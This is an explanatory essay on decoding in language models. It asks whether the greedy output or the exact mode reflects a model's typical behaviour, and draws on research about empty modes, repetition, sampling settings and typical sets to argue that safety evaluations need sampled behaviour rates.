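# Is a language model's most probable output a fair picture of its dispositions?

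## What is a model's most probable output, and does greedy decoding find it?

A large language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A question therefore has many possible replies, a few of them likely and most very unlikely. A separate procedure, called the decoding method, uses these probabilities to produce the one reply that a user sees. People who test models for safety can't inspect every possible reply, so they inspect a few. Very often they inspect only one per prompt, which they get by taking the most likely next word at every step.

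Evaluators have a practical reason to ask whether a model's most probable reply is a fair picture of how it tends to behave, because users mostly get replies produced by random draws. According to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, object that developers deploy models with random draws but test them without any. A model whose most probable reply to a dangerous request is a refusal could pass such a test and still help with the request some of the time.

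### Tokens, whole replies and the greedy shortcut

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A special token ends the text. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given the tokens before it. This is the chain rule:

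P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(end | prompt, all earlier tokens)

The output distribution consists of the probabilities of all complete replies to one prompt. It is too large to write out in full, since Aboulalaâ estimates that there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A hundred-token reply in which every token had a probability of 0.9 would have an overall probability of about 1 in 38,000.

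The mode is the complete reply with the highest probability. Greedy decoding, which evaluators often call "temperature 0", picks the most probable next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks the end token. The resulting text is the greedy output. This procedure takes little compute, but it can miss the mode, because the most probable reply may begin with a token that is slightly less probable than another. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) makes this point and adds that greedy decoding is still widely used, for instance in Google's report on its Gemini models.

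### An example in which three answers come apart

Suppose a user sends a borderline request, and the model's probabilities look like this:

| First token | Probability | What follows | Likeliest single reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.30 | always a refusal, in several wordings | 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| "Could" | 0.25 | a clarifying question, nearly always the same one | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 |
| "Sure" | 0.15 | compliance, in many wordings | far below 0.15 |
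| "Here" | 0.15 | compliance, in many wordings | far below 0.15 |
| "To" | 0.15 | compliance, in many wordings | far below 0.15 |

Greedy decoding picks "I" as the first token, and every continuation from there is a refusal. The mode is the clarifying question, which has a probability of 0.225, two and a half times that of the likeliest refusal. Greedy decoding misses it because the question's first token is five percentage points less probable than "I". The model most often complies, with a total probability of 0.45, but that probability is spread over so many wordings that none is close to being the most probable output.

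The question "what does the model do with this request?" therefore has three defensible answers. A test with greedy decoding gives 100% refusal, however often the evaluator repeats it, although the model's refusal rate is 30%. If the request is harmful, a model that helps with it almost half the time gets a perfect score. The test can also overstate harm. If the "I" branch had held the harmful replies, the test would have shown 100% harm from a model that gives harmful replies 30% of the time.

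The numbers are invented to make the answers differ, but the mechanism is ordinary. Spreading a behaviour over many wordings lowers the probability of each wording without changing the behaviour's total probability.

### Why not just search for the mode?

The obvious fix is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial replies (the beam width). At each step it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. With a width of one it is greedy decoding, as Zenn and Geiping (2026) note in *When are likely answers right?* With a width of two it finds the most probable reply in the example. It keeps both "I" and "Could" at the first step, and after that the clarifying question always stays in the top two because its probability never falls below 0.225. The refusals total only 0.30, so at most one of them can be more probable than the question, and no compliant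 opening has more than 0.15.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) computed a translation model's most probable German output for each of 2,169 English sentences. Greedy decoding missed it for 73.6% of the sentences. A beam of width 10 missed it for 57.7%, and a beam of width 100, which took ten times as long, still missed it for 53.6%. The model was small, so these percentages probably don't carry over to a current chatbot, but they show that greedy decoding can miss a real model's most probable output more often than it finds it.

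Their exact search finds the true mode by using the fact that adding a token to a text can't raise its probability. Once the search has found one complete reply, it can drop every opening that is already less probable than that reply. In the example, once it has found the clarifying question, which has probability 0.225, it can drop "Sure", "Here" and "To" immediately, and it needs to explore the "I" branch only until all the openings there fall below 0.225.

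In *MAP's not dead yet* (MAP decoding means searching for the mode), Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran this method on language models with 7 billion parameters, using a single graphics processor. The pruning works best when the mode is fairly probable, and in both studies the mode was often an empty text. When Yoshida and colleagues searched smaller models for the most probable reply of a given length, the probability to beat was much lower, so the search had to go much deeper before it could discard anything. They stopped at 12 tokens, while a typical chatbot reply has hundreds.

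There is also a reason to doubt that a cleverer search will make the cost go away in general. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that finding the mode is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof builds an artificial model around a logic puzzle with m yes-or-no variables:

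1. The model writes m coin flips, which stand for a proposed solution.
2. If the flips solve the puzzle, the text ends there, with a probability of 1/2^m.
3. If they don't, the model adds one more coin flip before it stops, which gives the text half that probability.

Finding the most probable text therefore solves the puzzle, if it has a solution. Drawing a random text from the same model takes little computation, only the coin flips and a check.

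Trauger and Tewari (2025) show in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* that a decoder that can only look up next-token probabilities needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the text to guarantee the best text for every possible distribution. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) had already studied simple recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*. They showed that no algorithm finds the most probable text in all cases, and that the problem is NP-complete even with a modest cap on length.

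These are all worst-case results, and some cases are easier. The most useful easy case for an evaluator is a reply with a probability above one half. Such a reply must be the mode, as *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* observes, because all other replies together have less probability. Greedy decoding will also find it. Each of its tokens must have more than half of the probability at its own step, since otherwise the product couldn't exceed one half, so no other token can be more probable. Greedy output and the mode therefore coincide when one wording has most of the probability, as might happen for a factual question with a one-word answer. They can differ when a prompt has many acceptable wordings, as many prompts in safety tests do.

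Approximations help somewhat in cases of intermediate difficulty. Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, look ahead from each candidate token by completing the text greedily, and get more probable texts than plain greedy decoding with modest extra computation. Another option is to draw N replies at random and keep the most probable, which approaches the mode as N grows. Ten draws from the example would include the clarifying question about 92% of the time. If the mode were a long reply with a probability of 1 in 38,000, ten draws would almost never include it.

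### Sampling, and the settings that bend it

Sampling needs no search, because it draws each token at random according to its probability. Over many runs, the example's reply begins with "I" 30% of the time and with "Could" 25% of the time. By the chain rule, each complete reply then occurs with exactly the probability it has in the output distribution. Trauger and Tewari prove that this holds for any distribution. Methods that choose one token at a time can therefore sample whole replies exactly, but they aren't guaranteed to find the most probable one.

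Developers usually adjust the probabilities, most often with temperature, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, the most probable tokens become more probable, and as T approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding. At T = 0.5, refusals in the example rise from 30% to 41% and compliance falls from 45% to 31%, so refusal replaces compliance as the most common behaviour even though the model hasn't changed.

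A low temperature shifts sampling towards the greedy output, which is not necessarily the mode. Zenn and Geiping show that, in general, no temperature applied to tokens has the same effect as sharpening the probabilities of whole replies. In the example, setting T = 0.5 squares the token probabilities, which makes a refusal more likely than the clarifying question. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies would instead make the clarifying question more likely, because nearly all of its probability is in one wording.

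Two other settings remove tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities and draws from those tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the group shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when they don't. In the example, top-k with k = 2 would remove compliance and leave 55% refusals and 45% questions. The values people use remove much less. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried k from 5 to 100 in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, and Aboulalaâ gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p. Any of these would keep all five first tokens. But p = 0.95 could easily remove an opening with a probability of 2%, which might be the one that matters in a safety test.

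An evaluator should therefore ask which settings users will get, but can't always find out. Aboulalaâ reports that DeepSeek publishes a temperature of 0.6 and a p of 0.95 for its models, while the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't disclose the settings of their chat products.

### From wordings to behaviours

Safety questions are seldom about wordings. Someone who wants to know whether a model refuses doesn't care which of a hundred possible refusals it produces. Answering the question takes a judge, meaning a classifier or a second model that labels each reply as showing the behaviour or not. The behaviour rate for a prompt is then the total probability of the replies that show it:

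rate(behaviour | prompt) = sum of P(reply | prompt) over all replies that show the behaviour

The idea goes by several names. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the "elicitation probability" of a query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call the same quantity "query-risk" when the replies are harmful. A behaviour rate is only as accurate as its judge, and it applies only to one prompt under one set of decoding settings, as the temperature example showed.

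Estimating a rate is much easier than finding a mode, because the evaluator only has to sample some replies and count. With 100 samples, an estimate of a 30% refusal rate will typically be off by four or five percentage points. Even if none of the 100 replies is bad, the true rate of bad replies could still be nearly 3%, according to the 95% confidence bound that Scholten and colleagues use.

A greedy refusal score of 80% means that the greedy output was a refusal for 80% of the prompts. This is compatible with a wide range of refusal rates when each prompt is sampled repeatedly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes a similar measurement. It sets the temperature to 0, so each prompt has exactly one output, and estimates how often a randomly drawn prompt leads to a particular token. All of the randomness comes from the prompts. Adding prompts doesn't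 remove the difference between greedy scores and sampled rates, because a thousand prompts like the one in the example would still give 100% by greedy decoding and 30% by sampling.

The quantities an evaluator might reasonably want differ considerably in how much work they take. The greedy output takes one run. Finding the mode, the single most probable output, takes a search that may never finish. Finding the most common behaviour, the one with the largest total probability over all its wordings, takes a judge and a modest number of samples, or more if two behaviours are nearly tied. Estimating behaviour rates also takes a judge, and enough samples to bring the error within the evaluator's tolerance.

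The tail consists of replies so rare, even taken together, that they appear only after many samples. The example's table has no row for them. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 to the same request contained something far worse than ordinary compliance. The greedy output would still be the same refusal, and 100 samples would almost certainly not include the worse reply. But users query language models billions of times a day, as Angell and colleagues point out, so replies this rare could still reach some of them.

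## Why is the most probable text often empty or repetitive?

In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne found that for 51.8% of the English sentences they gave their translation model, the most probable German translation was an empty text, meaning the end token with nothing before it. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The most probable translations scored 2.1, compared with 29.3 for greedy decoding and 30.3 for beam search with a width of 10.

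Three other translation models had the same problem. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one, and 25.8% with a larger and better version of the original model. The problem was worst for long sentences, and above 40 tokens almost every mode was empty. Banning the empty text helped only a little. When Stahlberg and Byrne required every translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source, many of the modes were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source's length. They concluded that the model is generally biased towards short texts, and that translation systems work only because beam search makes "just the right amount" of errors.

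### Loops in GPT-2

A few months earlier, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) had described a different fault, repetition, in a different kind of model, GPT-2 Large. This is a general language model with 762 million parameters that continues whatever text it gets. Holtzman and colleagues used it to continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

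| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. The human passages had a perplexity of about 12, which means the model gave their tokens an average probability of about one in twelve. It gave the tokens of the greedy passages an average probability of about two thirds. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that this gap is a permanent feature of language, because people avoid stating the obvious.

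That would explain why very probable text doesn't read like human text, but not why it loops. For the loops, Holtzman and colleagues point to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase raises the probability the model gives to repeating it again. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including random ones. Greedy decoding can't escape such a loop because, as *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains, it keeps only one candidate text and always picks the token that the last repetition made more probable. It therefore continues until it hits a length limit.

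Sampled text, by contrast, usually drifts into nonsense if it is long enough, which is reflected in its perplexity of 22.73. This happens because thousands of individually unlikely tokens together hold a noticeable share of the probability at each step, so a long sample will usually include some bad ones. Holtzman and colleagues invented top-p sampling to exclude these tokens.

Researchers still disagree about where the feedback comes from. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) reports too much repetition even in single next-token predictions and links it to the usual training objective, which rewards a high probability for each next token. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) divides the explanations into two groups: repetition in the training text and copying mechanisms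 inside the trained network. The best evidence for the training-text explanation is an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on more and less repetitive data, and also reduced the model's attention to repeated words during training.

Vera Zúñiga's test compares 17 existing models using a simplified form of greedy decoding in which the model's input is only the last two tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43% of random starting pairs led to a token that then repeated forever. In GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text, only 5% did, so the training text can't be the whole explanation for this kind of loop. But models ordinarily have far more than two tokens of context, and in four of six models the effect had vanished by the time the window reached 16 tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) nevertheless finds that loops have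 returned in models trained to reason at length.

### How often the mode actually appears

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, objected to how people were interpreting these results. They argued that we can infer little about the distribution a model has learned from a bad translation at the mode, because the mode is only one output. Even if the mode is short, the model's translations may not be too short on average.

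Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence. When the test sentences resembled the training data, the empty translation appeared at least once for between 7.2% and 29.1% of them, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, it appeared about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples on average. They didn't search for the exact modes, but they accept that many of them are probably empty. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, and better than the outputs of beam search, which were usually too short.

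The distributions were also very flat. On average, the different translations among 1,000 samples together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability. For the Nepali and Sinhala models, they covered less than 1% on sentences from other sources. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translation has so little probability that it "can be considered essentially arbitrary", and relate this to typicality in information theory.

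Calling the mode "arbitrary" seems too strong. An arbitrary mode should be a different odd text each time, but for half of Stahlberg and Byrne's sentences it was the same one, the empty translation. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one has to judge a model by its whole distribution, but examines what causes the bad modes.

The problem may depend on how many acceptable answers a task has. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained the same architecture to translate and to correct grammar. A sentence has many good translations but usually only a few good corrections. In grammar correction, the most probable output had about 40% of the probability on average. Beam search always found it with beams wider than 10, and widening the beam didn't reduce quality. In translation,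 a beam of width 500 still missed the most probable output for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair, and quality fell sharply as beams got wider.

*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) reports a similar dependence on the task with ordinary decoding methods. More probable texts tended to be better in translation but worse in story writing, where many different continuations are acceptable.

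### Empty modes in instruction-following models

Translation models are small and specialised, so the problem might disappear in larger, general ones. In 2023 Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on a wider range of models, including LLaMA-7B, a base model trained only to continue text, and Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA-7B trained further on instructions and conversations. They gave all three the same 1,000 instructions.

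| Model | Inputs with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English translation model | 57.7% | falls with sentence length |
| GPT-2 trained on short stories | 28.7% | 4 to 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 2.5 in a million |

LLaMA-7B's most probable reply is empty for seven instructions out of ten, but someone sampling from it would typically get an empty reply only about once in 9,000 tries. An empty reply can be the most probable at such low odds because each other possible reply is even less probable. For example, a hundred-token reply with a probability of 0.9 at every token is only about a quarter as probable as an empty reply typically is from LLaMA-7B.

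Further training on instructions made empty modes much rarer, which makes sense because every example in that training had a full response, but not all the non-empty modes were good. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's most probable reply was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA-7B's often repeated the prompt. When LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode, the instruction was usually a factual question with one answer. Alpaca and Guanaco tended to have empty modes for open-ended questions.

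### Is the model at fault?

Stahlberg and Byrne attribute this to model error. A good translation model should give an empty translation almost no probability, and theirs didn't. They cite Murray and Chiang's suggestion for how this could happen. At the first step, the model has to divide probability between the end token and all the longer translations combined, before it has generated any of them, and it may give the longer translations too little.

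Some evidence supports this. The better of Stahlberg and Byrne's two Transformer models had half as many empty modes as the other. Yoshida and colleagues favour a different explanation but accept this one for their story model. Its training stories were clean, so a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000 for a missing ending "definitely represents model error", probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

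A second possibility is that the true distribution's modes, its most probable texts, are lost at some stage between that distribution and the finished system. Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, looked for that stage. Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so they made a miniature language with 7 tokens and texts of at most 10 tokens. It has about 12 million possible texts, few enough to rank them all. They drew a training set from the true distribution, trained a small recurrent network on that set, and decoded from the network.

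Their measure, the mode recovery cost, is how far down a later ranking you must go to find all the top texts from an earlier one. Suppose you must go down to the trained model's 5,000th most probable text to find all of the 200 most probable texts in the true distribution. The mode recovery cost is then 5,000, compared with 200 for a perfect match.

The losses began with data collection, before any training, because a finite sample distorts the ranking of texts. They were worst when the true distribution combined regular patterns with texts that broke them. Kulikov and colleagues think this is the closest of their cases to real data, and here the trained network did even worse than its training set. But when the true distribution came from a network of the same type, the trained network sometimes recovered the most probable texts better than the training set did.

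This is a good way to pose the question, but the miniature language is very different from English. The experiment also does little to explain why an empty text so often replaces the lost modes, beyond the observation that these recurrent networks give high probabilities to short texts.

### Why a perfect model can have a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues use a few lines of arithmetic to argue that even a very good model, with enough data, might not have good modes, although both explanations above suggest that it would.

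Suppose that an input has N good outputs, all equally likely, and that the training data also contain some noise. A fraction ε of the examples have one of M bad outputs instead, again all equally likely. A perfect model reproduces these proportions exactly:

1. Each good text has probability (1 − ε)/N.
2. Each bad text has probability ε/M.
3. A bad text is more probable than any good one when ε/M > (1 − ε)/N.
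4. Multiplying both sides by N × M gives εN > (1 − ε)M, which rearranges to ε > M/(N + M).

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and there are 10 bad texts, the threshold is 10/30, so the most probable text stays good until a third of the data are bad. Now suppose the abstract of a scientific paper can be written well in 2^100 ways, the number produced by a hundred independent choices between two wordings. With the same 10 bad texts, the threshold drops to about 7.9 × 10^-30.

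No real dataset is that clean. If one example in a trillion is bad, each bad abstract has a probability of 10^-13 and each good one less than 10^-30. The mode is then a bad abstract, more than 10^17 times as probable as any good one. Someone who samples from the model will still get a bad abstract only one time in a trillion, so the model practically never writes its most probable output, even though it has made no error.

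Yoshida and colleagues call such bad texts low-entropy distractors. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread, and these texts are the most probable because their probability is spread over so few variants. The empty text is the extreme case because it has only one version. A copy of the input is another example. In 2018, Ott and colleagues found that copies in the training data led translation models to give copying too much probability, and that wider beams then produced copies more often.

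By the same argument, if each extra word doubles the number of good outputs, the probability of the empty text has to halve with each extra word to keep it from becoming the most probable output. In the Chinese-English translation model, that probability did fall as the source got longer, but much more slowly than that, and longer sources had empty modes more often. Model error alone would not easily explain why the mode got worse while the model got better at avoiding empty outputs, or why grammar correction doesn't have this problem.

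A perfect model could have bad modes, but that doesn't show that any actual bad mode is free of model error. Showing that would require knowing how often empty responses occur in LLaMA-7B's training data, which Yoshida and colleagues don't measure. Most plausibly, the empty text is the mode mainly because probability is spread across many good outputs, and model error adds some of the small probability it needs to outrank each of them. If so, better training would lower the rate of bad outputs, but the mode for long, open-ended prompts might still be bad.

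### What lies underneath the empty text

If only a few distractors are more probable than the good texts, removing those distractors should leave a good text as the most probable. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of a given length.

One input was a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The translation model's most probable output was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at about 1 in 15,000. The margin could be much smaller in the story model. After four sentences about a girl and her telescope, an empty ending had a probability of 1 in 2,400, compared with 1 in 2,900 for "Sarah never looked back".

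Nearly all of these length-conditional modes were fluent and on topic when the length allowed a complete sentence. When Stahlberg and Byrne had earlier restricted exact search to outputs of the same length as the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above the 37.0 that beam search scored on the same sentences. These findings count against the idea that high probability is bad in itself.

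Yoshida and colleagues ran this search only up to 12 tokens, though, and only on the translation and story models. For LLaMA-7B they used an ordinary beam search with a classifier that steered it away from poor outputs. Human raters preferred the steered replies 55.0% of the time and the unsteered ones 30.5% of the time. This shows that some of LLaMA-7B's fairly probable replies are decent, but the method can't establish what the exact modes look like at realistic lengths.

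### When the samples are worse than the mode

Noise can also spoil the samples and leave the mode intact. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model of good 100-word stories in which every word independently has a 1 in 10 chance of a spelling mistake. A typical sample has ten mistakes. The chance of a sample without any is 0.9^100, or about 2.7 × 10^-5. (Their paper prints 10^-100, which is the chance that all hundred words are misspelt.)

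The most probable story has no spelling mistakes, because at every word the correct spelling is at least nine times as probable as any particular misspelling. Greedy decoding would also produce a story without mistakes, for the same reason. Someone who looked only at the most probable output would wrongly conclude that the model spells perfectly, but would see misspellings after drawing a few samples.

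Whether a fault shows up in the most probable output therefore depends on how varied its forms are. A rare fault that always has the same wording can be the most probable output even though the samples look fine. If a common fault takes thousands of forms, it can be in practically every sample without ever appearing in the most probable output.

### What the mode is the right answer to

The mode is exactly the right choice for one task, which is guessing a model's random reply word for word. If you get one point for a perfect match and nothing otherwise, your expected score for any guess is the probability that the model produces it, so the mode is the best guess. Statisticians call this scoring rule 0-1 loss. Under it, a guess that differs from the reply by one comma scores no better than an empty one.

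Eikema and Aziz point out that hardly anyone judges translations this way, since two different translations can both be good. Aboulalaâ concludes more generally that maximising probability is the wrong objective for text, and that a better search for the mode won't fix the problem.

The alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding. It replaces the exact match with a measure of similarity, and chooses the output that is on average most similar to what the model might write:

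best output = the y with the highest average of similarity(y, y′), where y′ is a random draw from the model

In practice, one draws some samples, compares each with all the others, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity. An empty text scores badly even if it is the most probable output, because it resembles almost nothing else the model writes. Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples per sentence and an automatic measure of overlap, and got better translations than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala but somewhat worse ones for German.

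Under the same rule, a safety evaluator who looks for the mode is implicitly scoring replies by exact match. In the earlier example of the borderline request, exact matching makes the clarifying question the best single guess, because it is the mode. If two replies instead count as similar whenever a judge gives them the same label, a refusal scores 0.30, a question 0.25 and any compliant reply 0.45, so the best choice is a compliant reply. An evaluator who cares about behaviour and not wording has already rejected exact matching, the scoring rule that makes the mode the best guess.

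### Which of these findings apply to greedy decoding?

The most striking results above concern the exact mode, which safety evaluators almost never compute. They use greedy decoding instead. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, the mode was empty for 51.8% of sentences, but greedy decoding never produced an empty translation.

Greedy decoding compares possible next tokens, not whole texts, so it returns an empty reply only if the end token is the most probable first token. In LLaMA-7B, the end token typically has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming first, and some other token is nearly always far more probable. The empty reply can still be the most probable text, because the probability of a longer reply falls with each added token.

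Greedy decoding mostly avoids low-entropy distractors for the same reason. In the abstracts example, the bad texts together have a trillionth of the probability at the first word and each of the two good options has almost half, so greedy decoding picks a good option there and at the following words. It could switch to a bad text only if that text began with the words already chosen, and with these numbers the two would have to match for more than forty words.

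Holtzman and colleagues, on the other hand, found the loops using greedy decoding and beam search. They didn't compute GPT-2's exact modes, and there are signs that the modes look different. On a prompt about a herd of unicorns, beam search with a width of 32 kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With a width of 64 or more, the output ended immediately. So a more thorough search can replace a loop with an empty text, and a loop in greedy output is no evidence that the mode loops.

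Eikema and Aziz's argument partly carries over to greedy decoding. A long greedy reply is one of an enormous number of possible texts, so its probability is usually minute. That alone doesn't make it unrepresentative, because any sample of the same length also has a minute probability. A greedy refusal could be one of thousands of similar refusals the model might give, or it could be the only one. We can find out by drawing samples and comparing them with the greedy reply.

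## How do a model's typical outputs differ from its most probable one?

When a prompt has many possible replies, random samples rarely include the most probable one. Long samples tend to have a similar probability per token. Information theorists call the outputs with about this probability per token the typical set, and they have proved that, under certain conditions, the set holds nearly all the probability. Their theorem applies directly to coin flips but has to be modified for language models.

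The surprisal of an event is −log2 of its probability, in bits. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Token probabilities multiply, so their surprisals add, and the most probable reply is the one with the lowest total surprisal. Entropy is the average surprisal of a random draw:

entropy = sum of P(outcome) × −log2 P(outcome) over all outcomes

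Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token, in bits. Holtzman and colleagues' plain samples from GPT-2 averaged about 4.5 bits of surprisal per token, and the greedy passages averaged about 0.6.

### A biased coin

The teaching page *Typical Sets* considers 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. The most probable string is all heads, which is about 10^12 times as probable as any one string with exactly 80 heads. But only one string is all heads, and about 5.4 × 10^20 strings have exactly 80.

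| Number of heads | Strings | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| 80 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^-22 | 10% |
| 76 to 84 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^-25 to 5 × 10^-20 | 74% |

Heads has a surprisal of 0.32 bits and tails has 2.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits per toss. The typical set contains the strings whose surprisal per toss differs from the entropy by less than a margin ε. With ε = 0.1, these are the strings with 76 to 84 heads. They make up about one in eleven million of all strings but have 74% of the probability. The all-heads string has a surprisal of only 0.32 bits per toss, so it is outside the set.

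With more tosses, the share of heads varies less, so at 1,000 tosses and the same ε, the typical set holds about 99.99% of the probability. The all-heads string has 0.32 bits per toss at any length, so it is never in the set.

### The equipartition property

The asymptotic equipartition property generalises this to other processes that produce symbols from a finite alphabet. It uses the entropy rate H, which is the entropy of the first n symbols divided by n, in the limit of large n. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, state the property for processes that meet two conditions. The process must be stationary, which means that the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the symbols before it and not on its position in the text. It must also be ergodic, which means that one long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole process. Then, for any ε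 above zero and long enough strings:

- the strings whose surprisal per symbol is within ε of H have more than 1 − ε of the total probability;
- there are roughly 2^(nH) of them.

"Equipartition" means that these strings have roughly equal log probabilities per symbol. In the coin example, a typical string with 84 heads is still 65,536 times as probable as one with 76.

The most probable string can be atypical even when tokens aren't independent. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) gives the example of a model with two tokens that repeats its last token with probability 0.9. Typical strings switch tokens about one time in ten, and their surprisal is close to the model's entropy rate of 0.47 bits per token. The most probable string repeats one token throughout, and its surprisal is only 0.15 bits per token.

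### Why text breaks the conditions

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) describe text generation by language models as "neither stationary nor ergodic" in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They found that the entropy of Llama models' next-token probabilities usually falls as an output goes on, even when the prompt is random characters. When they replaced the model's own text with random tokens, the entropy jumped and then fell again.

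Other researchers have found the opposite trend. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that entropy per token rises as a model generates text but stays stable in human text, and *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found a drift in GPT-2. Entropy per token changes in both sets of results, and the decoding settings may explain why the direction differs. Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which removes the unlikely tokens that turn long samples into nonsense.

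Ergodicity fails in a way that matters more for safety tests. Suppose that half of a model's 100-token replies to a request are refusals with about 0.2 bits per token, and half are compliant answers with about 2 bits per token. The average is about 1.1 bits per token, but almost no reply is close to that, so a typical set built around the average would exclude nearly everything the model writes. Any one refusal would also be about 10^54 times as probable as any one compliant answer, although the model complies half the time.

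Meister and colleagues point out that an end token is enough to make a model non-ergodic, since no other token can follow it. The fact that replies end also changes how the most probable output differs from typical ones. The all-heads sequence has too little surprisal per toss to be typical, but LLaMA-7B's empty reply, which typically has a probability of about 1 in 9,000, has about 13 bits of surprisal for its single token, far more than most tokens in a sample. Like other low-entropy distractors, it can still be the mode because its total surprisal is low.

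### An equipartition theorem for generated text

Mudireddy and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that doesn't assume a fixed entropy rate. They take the next-token distributions that the model passed through while writing a particular output, and average their entropies. Yang and colleagues call the sum of these entropies the realised entropy. The theorem says that a long random output will almost certainly have a surprisal per token close to its own average entropy. It doesn't require the process to be stationary or ergodic, and the proof is short:

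1. At each step, take the surprisal of the token drawn and subtract the entropy of the distribution it came from. Entropy is average surprisal, so this difference is zero on average, whatever the earlier tokens were.
2. The differences at separate steps are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens depend on one another. The variance of their sum is the sum of their variances.
3. If every token the model can produce has a probability above some floor, such as 10^-10, each of these variances has an upper limit. The variance of the average difference then shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.
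4. A variable with a small variance is seldom far from its mean, so the chance of a gap larger than ε goes to zero as the output gets longer.

A reply is typical if its average surprisal per token is close to the model's average entropy along that reply, so a refusal and a compliant answer can both be typical. A refusal with 0.2 bits of surprisal per token is typical if the entropy along it is also about 0.2 bits, and a compliant answer is typical if both are about 2 bits.

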